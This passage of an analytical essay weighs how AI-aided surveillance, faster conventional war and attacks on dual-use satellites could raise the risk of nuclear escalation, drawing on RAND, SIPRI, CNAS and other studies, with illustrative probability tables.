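But submarines have been vulnerable before. Lieber and Press say that during periods of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Winter-Levy agrees that the American navy was better at this than most people realize, from about the 1960s to the 1980s, but says it never came close to making a disarming strike possible. Both accounts can be true because the Soviet Union also had missiles on land. The navy succeeded largely because Soviet submarines were noisy, had to pass through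 narrow waters and were slow to adapt. A navy can correct at least some of these weaknesses. It can also broadcast recordings of a submarine as a decoy, or keep its submarines close to home behind its own sensors, as Russia and China generally do.

Former officials disagree about how long submarines can stay hidden. In the ChinaTalk interview, Vaddi says that AI is not close to making the oceans transparent, though even a 10% increase in the risk to submarines might change how the United States deploys its weapons. McGuire is "profoundly worried" because he thinks AI will need much less signal to find a submarine hundreds of feet long. He says the United States cannot count on keeping one hidden for even the next 5 to 10 years. Tom Stefanick, whose work Winter-Levy recommends, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least twenty years.

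The physics supports Vaddi and Stefanick, since nobody has identified a long-range signal from a slow, deep submarine that better software alone could pick out. Despite his fears, McGuire would still build the next American class, the Columbia, but he wants the government to plan for the possibility that it will not stay invulnerable. That is reasonable for a submarine that may serve for decades, even if he is wrong about the next ten years.

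### What a large lead in AI could change

Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks most of these obstacles are financial. In his view, hidden forces have been safe because finding and destroying all of them at once has been too expensive, not because it is physically impossible. He argues that by the mid-2030s, AI could do most of the engineering and paperwork behind military hardware and cut its cost roughly tenfold. A country with a large lead in AI could then build radar constellations, underwater drones and tens of thousands of space-based interceptors while its rival was still paying the old prices for countermeasures.

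Pimpale uses a cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for a weapon with what the other pays to neutralize it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender spends ten times as much as the attacker. Pimpale's hypothetical $100,000 interceptor would reverse that ratio, but it would require a hundredfold cost reduction. The tenfold reduction he forecasts would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, only matching the cost of the missile.

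The tenfold figure is optimistic. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, in which research and development takes 28% to 48% of spending, administration 21% to 22%, and producing and launching the rockets 31% to 51%. If AI did all the research, development and administration for free and production costs stayed the same, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require AI to remove most of the production cost. Pimpale has some reason to expect savings there, since production includes engineers' time. For example, a device that helps satellites orient themselves can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But the cost of metal, fuel and welding would limit the savings.

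Pimpale's list of what the weaker state could do includes building more weapons, sabotaging the leader's AI projects and negotiating a treaty. It leaves out cheap options such as netting, plywood decoy launchers and faster driving. These don't require advanced AI, and the weaker state can keep adding them while the leader builds its satellites. Pimpale would have to show that they cost more than the leader spends to counter them.

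Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive because a country hiding its weapons doesn't need to match the leading country's technology. It only needs to leave enough doubt that a first strike seems intolerably risky. Even a government that could carry out such a strike might choose not to. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for several years after 1945, and it did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union.

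Winter-Levy and Lalwani make an exception for very rapid progress, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. The outcome would then depend on whether the leading country could turn better AI into military advantage faster than its rivals could adapt. Armed forces would still need time to test new tools and retrain, but Winter-Levy and Lalwani think governments should take the possibility seriously.

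Winter-Levy distinguishes between advances that would give the rival warning and those that might not. Thousands of new satellites or sensors would be visible for years before they were complete, and the rival could respond. An upgrade to the software that analyzes existing intelligence might be invisible. Sensors may already be collecting the data needed to find land-based launchers, but there may be too few people to examine it, so a software breakthrough could expose some launchers almost overnight. Most of the data needed to find submarines doesn't exist, so the same breakthrough would probably leave them about as hard to find in the open ocean as before.

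### Large and small arsenals

If each launcher has the same chance of being destroyed, a small force like North Korea's is much easier to eliminate completely than a large one like Russia's. The table again assumes that the outcome for each launcher is independent of the others.

| Launchers | Average survivors at 95% | Chance that none survives at 95% | Chance that none survives at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
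| 10 | 0.5 | 60% | 90% |
| 30 | 1.5 | 21% | 74% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 300 | 15 | About 1 in 5 million | 5% |

An attacker with a 95% chance of success against each launcher would have no realistic chance of destroying all of 300 launchers, but better than even odds of destroying all of ten. A small state usually also has less land to hide launchers in, and the attacker can concentrate sensors and warheads on it. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016), mobile missiles are the basis of deterrence for the newer nuclear states in East Asia, South Asia and the Middle East. Lieber and Press likewise expect the strongest countries to keep arsenals that can survive, and weaker ones to struggle to do so.

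Russia's and the United States' retaliatory forces are among the least vulnerable. An attacker would have to destroy hundreds of silos, several submarines and some bombers at nearly the same time, plus mobile launchers in Russia's case. A breakthrough against one type of weapon would still leave the others. China also has silos, mobile launchers and submarines, as well as a large territory, but its submarines are easier to monitor than American ones because they must use certain passages.

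Britain is unusual because it relies entirely on submarines for nuclear retaliation and normally has only one on patrol. If an enemy had a 5% chance of finding any given submarine, Britain would face a 5% chance of losing its only one at sea. A navy with eight at sea would face a chance far below one in a billion of losing them all, if the detections were independent. A new detection method that worked on every submarine would erase most of that difference, because the detections would be correlated. Britain is protected because one quiet submarine in the Atlantic is extremely hard to find. Killing the government would not rule out retaliation, since each submarine carries a letter from the prime minister that may order its commander to retaliate.

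The danger also depends on how well the opponent can search. North Korea has to hide its launchers from the United States, which has the best surveillance of any country and allies nearby. Pakistan worries mainly about India, which has far fewer sensors, so Pakistan's launchers may be safer than a comparison of numbers would suggest. The claim that AI-aided surveillance threatens retaliation is therefore strongest for a small land-based force facing a technologically advanced enemy, and North Korea is currently the clearest example. Its government can't find out how many of its launchers American software has already identified, so it may disperse them or loosen its control over them well before that number is high enough to threaten its ability to retaliate.

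## How conventional automation can raise nuclear risk without an automated launch

A government that worries about its hidden missiles has to guess how well the enemy's software can find them, and it may act on a wrong guess. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) argues that a system for tracking launchers "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". Geist, a RAND researcher, thinks better deception could cancel out AI's benefits for surveillance, so he can doubt that such a system would work and still expect it to do harm.

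Automated conventional forces could lead a human leader to order a nuclear strike by raising fears that the country's nuclear forces will be found. They might also inflict a conventional defeat so fast that leaders have no time to find another way out, or hit satellites and communications links that the enemy's nuclear forces need. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (SIPRI, 2025), by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, concentrates on such non-nuclear uses of AI and calls their influence on escalation "relatively underexplored".

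### What a frightened state does

The argument from fear runs like this:

1. A state comes to believe that a rival can find its hidden nuclear weapons.
2. It expects to lose them early in a war, perhaps to conventional weapons.
3. It changes its forces or its rules so that it could still retaliate.
4. The changes leave more room for mistakes, or they alarm the rival.
5. In a crisis, someone orders a nuclear strike that nobody would have ordered under the old arrangements.

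The rest of the argument can follow even if the belief in the first premise is false. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), by CNA, an American research organization that works mainly for the Navy, lists the difficulty of judging how AI affects the military balance as a nuclear risk in its own right.

How dangerous the third premise is depends on what the state chooses to do.

| Response | How it protects retaliation | How it could lead to nuclear use |
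|---|---|---|
| Build more weapons | Some survive even if the enemy finds most of them | The rival fears a first strike and builds more too |
| Disperse them | The enemy has to hit many places at once | The rival mistakes dispersal for preparation to attack |
| Launch on warning | The weapons leave before the enemy's arrive | A false alarm starts a war |
| Delegate authority | Officers can retaliate if the leaders are dead | More people can start a war by mistake |

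Building more weapons may even make a crisis safer, since a state with 300 launchers has less reason to panic than a state with 30. Delegating launch authority is harder to defend because a small risk from each commander adds up. Suppose, for illustration, that in a crisis each of 20 commanders has a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing when the leader would not have wanted it. The chance that at least one of them fires is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%.

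Fear can also tempt a leader to fire first. Let *q* be the chance, as he sees it, that the enemy is about to attack his nuclear forces. Let *F* be his loss if he fires first, and *W* his loss if he waits and the attack comes. If he waits and no attack comes, he loses nothing. Firing first looks better to him only if

**q > F / W**

If he puts *F* at 95 and *W* at 100, he has to be more than 95% sure that an attack is coming. Suppose he also believes that the enemy can find all his weapons, so that waiting would leave him unable to hit back or bargain. If that raises *W* to 150, he has to be only about 63% sure, but he must still think an attack more likely than not. We should therefore expect frightened states to change their posture long before they fire first, which would make the changes in the table the more common danger.

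Conventional weapons make a state's fear of losing its missiles more reasonable. Few leaders would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a border dispute, but Geist and Lohn point out that a threat to destroy missiles with conventional weapons is much more plausible. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, add that an attacker might expect its victim to hesitate before answering a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. If the attacker is wrong, the war becomes nuclear even though the attacker chose conventional weapons to avoid that.

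### What Russia and China have done

Russia offers the closest match to this theory. According to Geist and Lohn, Moscow believed around 2000 that mobile missiles would keep its deterrent safe, and it planned to scrap the big silo-based missiles it had inherited from the Soviet Union. It later invested in the Sarmat, a large silo-based missile that carries several warheads. An enemy knows where the silos are, so Russia would need to fire the missile during an attack or protect the silo with an active defense. Geist and Lohn write that fear for the mobile missiles seems to have led Russia to change its plans, and they describe a heated debate in the Russian military press about the country's vulnerability.

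The timing fits a fear of surveillance, but it doesn't show that AI was the particular concern. Geist and Lohn themselves say that Russian leaders also worried about American missile defenses and accurate conventional weapons. A heavy missile with several warheads helps against missile defenses whether or not an adversary can track truck-mounted missiles. The Poseidon underwater drone, which Russian television revealed in November 2015, also looks like a response to missile defenses, since it would travel beneath them.

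Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 is stronger evidence that some kind of automation can raise nuclear risk. It puts more emphasis on attacks from the air as a reason for using nuclear weapons, and it names drones. SIPRI's paper links this to Russian concern about Ukrainian drones, including ones with AI that struck bomber bases and an early-warning radar. But two of the reports it cites are about attacks that came after the revision and so can't have caused it: one on a bomber airfield in March 2025, and Operation Spider's Web that June. Moscow would also have worried about drones that pilots steer by radio. The doctrine shows that cheap conventional weapons can change what a nuclear state says about its threshold for nuclear use, but it doesn't show that AI caused the change.

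The evidence on China is thinner than the number of citations suggests. SIPRI thinks China is probably building up its nuclear arsenal partly because it worries about advanced American conventional weapons, which analysts expect to become more autonomous. Its source is *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence. The claim is also limited, because the worry is one factor among several and most of the autonomy is still to come.

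China has built hundreds of new missile silos. A state that feared better tracking might be expected to spend its money on missiles that are easier to hide than those in silos. But if it had given up on hiding them, it might rely on numbers and early launch instead, as Geist and Lohn describe in Russia. China could also want a larger arsenal for status, or to deter American intervention in a war over Taiwan. The silos are consistent with all these explanations, so their construction doesn't show which is right.

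Geist and Lohn's wider conclusions come from three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, with 16, 19 and 15 participants. The participants seemed to agree that advanced AI could severely damage strategic stability by 2040, but not on how or why. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces, but another group, which included an expert on fooling neural networks, disagreed. Geist and Lohn concede that the AI engineers who came were probably more interested in safety than most of their colleagues, so the workshops may have underrepresented people who expect little change. The workshops are therefore a useful source of arguments but weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

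### When a conventional war moves too fast

According to the argument from speed, a faster conventional war can lead to nuclear use even if the losing state doesn't fear a disarming strike. Suppose two nuclear states are fighting a conventional war, and one uses AI to find targets and assign weapons to them much faster than its enemy can. Within days the enemy loses its air defenses, its command posts and most of its ability to fight. Its leaders see defeat coming before diplomats have arranged a first meeting. They have little left except nuclear weapons, and one of them orders a nuclear strike.

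Losing a war faster leaves less time to negotiate a ceasefire, which can raise the risk of nuclear use. Suppose talks have a 5% chance of producing a ceasefire on any given day. The chance of a ceasefire before defeat is then about 79% (1 − 0.95³⁰) in a war that takes 30 days to lose, but 14% in one that takes 3 days. If leaders facing certain defeat would use nuclear weapons 5% of the time, the risk of nuclear use after defeat becomes certain rises from about 1.1% in the slow war to 4.3% in the fast one.

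However, the example leaves out accidents, which have less time to happen in a short war. Someone who thinks nuclear use would most likely come from a stray missile or a misread radar during a long war could reasonably prefer a short war.

Much of the writing on speed is hypothetical. CNAS (2021) reports that Chinese scholars imagine a battlefield "singularity", at which combat outruns human control, and that some Americans call a similar idea "hyperwar". CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* summarizes fears of "flash wars", by analogy with flash crashes, in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse within minutes. The fear is reasonable in one respect, because nobody has the authority to suspend a war as a stock exchange can suspend trading, but no flash war has taken place.

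In the RAND study *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) used a wargame to examine how autonomous systems might affect deterrence. They recommend that planners evaluate the escalatory potential of new systems and new ways of fighting, and that others play more scenarios. They seem to recognize that a single game can show that people might escalate in a certain way but gives almost no evidence of how often they would. The most useful idea in DefenceTalk's summary is that deterrence used to require people to try to understand other people, and now they also have to understand machines. For example, if a group of drones suddenly turns toward a border, the officers watching may not know whether a person ordered it.

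Burgess Laird, one of the study's co-authors, complains in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that "exaggerated forecasts" have too much influence on the debate about military AI. He gives as an example Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world. The paper's title shows that Laird still takes the danger seriously.

#### Plans for losing

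In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz gives the sceptics' best reply, which is that nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat. In many of the situations where a government expects to use nuclear weapons, its conventional forces are losing, so planners have long assumed stress and short deadlines. A fast defeat would not surprise them, and it would not by itself stop nuclear weapons from deterring.

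This is a good answer to the claim that speed would leave leaders without any plan, but a weaker answer to the claim that speed would make nuclear use more likely. If the plan for defeat includes nuclear weapons, a faster defeat brings leaders to that part of the plan sooner. The reply works best for a state whose nuclear weapons would survive the defeat. Such a state can still threaten retaliation after losing a battle, so its leaders don't need to decide immediately whether to use them.

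The pressure also depends on how each state arranges its launch decisions. SIPRI notes that Russia and the United States keep forces that can launch within minutes, while France has no launch-on-warning policy, and China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. A hasty decision would take longer to carry out in these last three countries. China may also require a collective body to approve nuclear use, whereas one leader decides in France, Russia and the United States. A committee guards against one person's panic but takes time to assemble, so a government expecting a very fast war might be tempted to abandon it.

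A hurried leader will also rely more on software that summarizes the war. SIPRI divides such software into programs that describe a situation, predict what will happen and recommend what to do. It expects AI to do well at puzzles, such as where a missile will land, and badly at mysteries, such as whether the enemy intends to stop advancing. That distinction is useful because the decision to use nuclear weapons depends heavily on the enemy's intentions. However, one of the SIPRI paper's supporting citations is wrong. Like Discover Magazine, the paper treats the 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues as a comparison of language models with people, which it was not.

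#### Ukraine and Iran

The war in Ukraine counts against a simple version of the argument. Both sides have used drones, cyberattacks, precision weapons and intelligence from space, and Trinkunas and Lin observe that none of this has so far contributed to nuclear escalation. They suggest, though they admit this may be too optimistic, that new technology lets states achieve a great deal on the battlefield without nuclear weapons. In the autumn of 2022, the Biden administration did seriously fear that Russia would use a nuclear weapon. But Russian troops were then losing ground to an army with very little AI, which suggests that the prospect of defeat matters more than how it comes about.

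But the war has also been slow. It tells us little about what Russia would do if it were losing in three days.

The American and Israeli campaign against Iran in 2026 was fast. The New Republic reports that it killed Iran's supreme leader and much of his security leadership and severely degraded the country's ability to produce missiles. According to *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, American officials say the bombing campaign made wide use of Maven and of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The same article describes a targeting mistake that killed at least 175 people, most of them children, at a school in Minab. It says it isn't clear whether either system played a part in that strike.

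Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the campaign could not show how a losing nuclear state behaves. It supports only the early part of the argument, that a modern air force with AI can do enormous damage to a government very quickly. Even for that part, no outsider has separated AI's contribution from that of spies, aircraft and weak Iranian defenses. The campaign may matter more for what other countries learned from it. A North Korean ruler who saw another country's leadership killed in an opening attack has a new reason to let his officers fire nuclear weapons without his order, regardless of how much of the targeting was automated.

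### Hitting missiles before they fire

The New Republic is most concerned about what American officers call "left of launch" operations, which come before launch on a left-to-right timeline. They include cyberattacks, sabotage and ordinary strikes on launchers and missile facilities. The magazine traces the first public use of the term to a 2014 memo by the heads of the Army and the Navy, who wanted cheaper ways to defend against missiles than interceptors alone.

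The New Republic says the tactic proved effective against North Korean missile tests under President Obama. That is hard to verify because new missiles often fail on their own. In 2019, a Trump administration review made attacks on missiles before launch part of missile defense, alongside interceptors and the protection of likely targets. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected at the time that this amounted to a first-strike capability.

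Grego's objection applies whatever the United States intends. To hit a missile shortly before it fires, a military has to know where it is, watch the crew prepare and have a weapon ready. A military that wanted to start a nuclear war by disarming its enemy would need the same three things. The missile's owner sees, at most, the preparations and has to decide which purpose they serve. A cyberattack creates even more uncertainty, because a government that suspects sabotage in its launch system can't easily tell whether its missiles will work. It may respond by giving the launch order earlier or by installing a cruder backup.

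AI adds to this risk mainly through prediction. Rhombus, which has the Air Force contract for strategic decision-making, reportedly tracks North Korean launches for an unnamed government. A president who was warned that a missile was about to launch could choose to strike it first. If the warning was false, the strike could start the war the president wanted to prevent, even with a human in the loop throughout.

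The same software might also calm a crisis. Rhombus officials told Politico that their product had spotted activity at Pakistani bases that observers could have mistaken for nuclear preparations, and had identified it as harmless. The company has an interest in telling that story, but it is plausible. Better information threatens stability mainly when the side that has it also plans to strike first.

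The link between left of launch and the Iran campaign is so far The New Republic's argument, not a reported event. Bombing a missile factory is different from destroying a missile minutes before launch. The article predicts that the methods that worked in Iran will spread to operations against nuclear weapons, citing contracts and officers' statements. This evidence makes the prediction reasonable for North Korea, which has few launchers, but much less reasonable for Russia.

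### The satellite example, step by step

Entanglement differs from fear and speed because the attacker may not intend to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. SIPRI gives several examples of equipment used for both conventional and nuclear missions. American stealth bombers that can carry nuclear bombs also practice attacks on ships. Russia's Iskander launchers fire short-range missiles with either conventional or nuclear warheads. American early-warning satellites detect both kinds of missile and can trigger missile defenses. An enemy that wants its conventional missiles to get past those defenses therefore has a reason to blind the satellites, which would also detect a nuclear attack.

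In Lin's example, an AI has permission to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. Lin covers the permission, the attack and the satellite owner's alarm in a few sentences. The table adds the steps that would have to come between and after these events, and the people who could interrupt them.

| Step | Who could stop it | What would get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A government gives an AI authority to attack satellites | Ministers or commanders, by refusing or by forbidding certain targets | Fear that the enemy's system will act faster |
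| 2. A conventional war begins and officers switch the AI on | The commander, by leaving it off | Ships and troops are under fire from guided weapons |
| 3. The AI selects its targets | Intelligence staff, by removing satellites that also serve nuclear forces | They may not know which ones do |
| 4. The AI attacks | A supervisor, if the system waits for approval | It already has permission, and jamming takes seconds |
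| 5. The satellites fail | The owner's engineers, by finding out why | A dead satellite sends no data about what killed it |
| 6. The owner suspects a coming nuclear strike | Leaders on both sides, by talking | The attacker may not know what its AI has hit |
| 7. Both sides put nuclear forces on alert | Either leader, by holding back | Each alert seems to confirm the other side's fear |
| 8. A leader orders nuclear use | The leader, or officers who refuse | Fear of losing the weapons |

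People can stop the sequence at every step, including two before the AI does anything. The AI removes one check at step 4. It also weakens another at step 6, because a leader who didn't choose the targets will find it harder to explain them.

The table also gives a way to measure what AI adds. Suppose that an officer at step 4 would have refused the attack with probability *r*. Without AI, the sequence continues past that step with probability 1 − *r*, and with AI it always continues. Automation therefore multiplies the risk of the whole sequence by

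**1 / (1 − r)**

If software replaces officers who would have refused half the time, the risk doubles. It rises tenfold if they would have refused 90% of the time, but by only 11% if they would have refused 10% of the time. The last figure may be the most realistic in a war in which the satellites were guiding missiles onto the officers' own ships. Software could even lower the risk, because a program with an accurate list of satellites that are off limits would apply it reliably at any hour, and a tired officer might not.

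Lin proposes six signs that an AI application in a nuclear context is less risky: the stakes are low, commercial users do something similar, people have time to review the output, there is a clear truth to check it against, the rest of the system can operate without it, and someone can limit the damage if it fails. An automated attack on satellites has few of these signs. The stakes are high, no company does anything like it, and a fast attack leaves no time for review. It is easy to check whether a satellite has gone silent but hard to check whether it served nuclear forces. Officers could still attack without the AI, which is one sign of lower risk. Whether someone could limit the damage depends on the weapon, because a satellite can recover from jamming but not from being shattered. A government that wanted the military benefit at less risk could limit the AI to jamming.

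CNAS uses three factors to judge such cases: the role of humans, whether the AI becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favors attack or defense. The second factor applies equally to the satellites. Losing two warning satellites is an emergency for a country that has only a handful but a nuisance for one that has hundreds, so an enemy gains less by attacking the larger fleet. CNAS therefore recommends investing in AI for the defense and resilience of space and computer systems to reduce the incentive to attack them. The American plan to put many more warning satellites in lower orbits should help for the same reason.

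Diplomacy could do most at step 6. Horowitz suggests an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modeled on the Cold War's Incidents at Sea Agreement, that would give governments a place to share information about the systems they deploy. It would not require anyone to inspect code, so it avoids the verification problem that Lin raises, but it would be of limited use in a war, when each side has reasons to lie.

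#### What happened when shared targets came under attack

Ukraine's attacks on Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar are the closest thing to a real test of entanglement. Conventional weapons, some of them using AI, damaged parts of Russia's nuclear deterrent and its warning system. Russia protested and changed its doctrine, but it did not use nuclear weapons. This is evidence against the claim that such attacks lead quickly to nuclear war.

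The explanation is probably that Russia had no reason to expect a nuclear strike. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and Russia still had its submarines, its missiles and other radars. An American attack on the same radar during a war would have looked very different. The case therefore shows that damage to shared equipment isn't enough by itself to make the owner expect a nuclear strike, because the owner must also face an enemy who could follow up with one.

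Wargames by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg give the sceptics some further support. Players escalated less when their side lost a drone than when it lost a crewed aircraft, as one would expect if leaders retaliate partly to avenge their dead. Satellites have no crews either, so leaders might show the same restraint after losing one.

The comparison is limited because losing a drone doesn't normally leave a country unable to see incoming missiles, and that blindness, rather than grief, creates the danger in Lin's example. Governments may also take more risks when no pilot can die. If a government sends drones on three times as many provocative missions for that reason, and each incident is half as likely to escalate, the total risk rises by half. Lin-Greenberg's result is good evidence about what follows a shootdown, but not about how many shootdowns there will be.

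### What would remain without AI

The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge makes the most general case against blaming technology, arguing that it is seldom an independent cause of escalation. In her account, governments choose aims and strategies for political reasons and look for technology that serves them. A future war could involve AI at every stage and still result from a decision to threaten the other side's deterrent. Trinkunas and Lin cite Matthew Kroenig as also doubting that new technology will outweigh politics.

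An American project of the late 1980s, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, fits Talmadge's view well. Geist and Lohn say it was meant to use the AI of the time to turn reconnaissance data into plans for B-2 bombers to attack Soviet mobile missiles. The United States wanted to hunt those missiles decades before machine learning made it look feasible, so AI did not create that goal.

But a cause can matter without being independent. If a government has wanted something dangerous for forty years and a new tool makes it possible, the tool has changed the risk. Talmadge's argument is strong against the claim that AI will push contented governments into nuclear war, but much weaker against the claim that AI will help ambitious ones do what they already wanted. It also provides a way to test each mechanism, by asking how much danger would remain without the AI.

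| Mechanism | What is already there | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of being found | Accurate missiles, spy satellites, missile defenses | Doubt about software that nobody outside can inspect, and that can improve without warning |
| Fast defeat | Air power, precision weapons, hypersonic missiles | More targets struck per day, and leaders who rely on machines to follow events |
| Shared satellites and links | Anti-satellite missiles, jamming, cyberattacks | Attacks without a person's approval, and faster discovery of weak points |

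In the row for shared satellites, most of the danger remains even without AI. China tested an anti-satellite weapon in 2007 and India did so in 2019, and neither needed machine learning to destroy its target. A country that loses a warning satellite will be just as frightened whether a program or a person chose the target. AI adds the factor of 1 / (1 − *r*), whose effect may be large or negligible.

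Horowitz grants that hypersonic missiles and other fast weapons could put pressure on leaders similar to that from AI, by leaving them less time to think. He finds AI distinctive because it adds speed and also makes it tempting to hand judgment to an algorithm. How much this temptation adds to the risk depends on how far leaders trust the algorithm, which nobody has measured in a war between nuclear states.

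AI probably adds most to a state's fear that its nuclear forces can be found, because the state can't watch a rival's software improve as it can watch the rival build satellites. This fear can do damage even if the technology doesn't work as hoped. Geist and Lohn, for example, cite missile defense as a case in which states destabilized an arms race by pursuing something that didn't work. SIPRI considers the pressure to adopt riskier nuclear postures greater for states with small arsenals, such as India, North Korea and Pakistan.

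The remedies for these dangers often have nothing to do with AI. Lin observes that a country without silo-based missiles would have less need to launch on warning, because it would have no missiles in the ground for an attack to destroy. He takes no position on whether the United States should give up its silos. A government could also stop using the same satellites for nuclear warning and conventional targeting, though this would be expensive. Either measure would reduce the chance of a mistaken nuclear order without requiring a definition of AI or code inspections.
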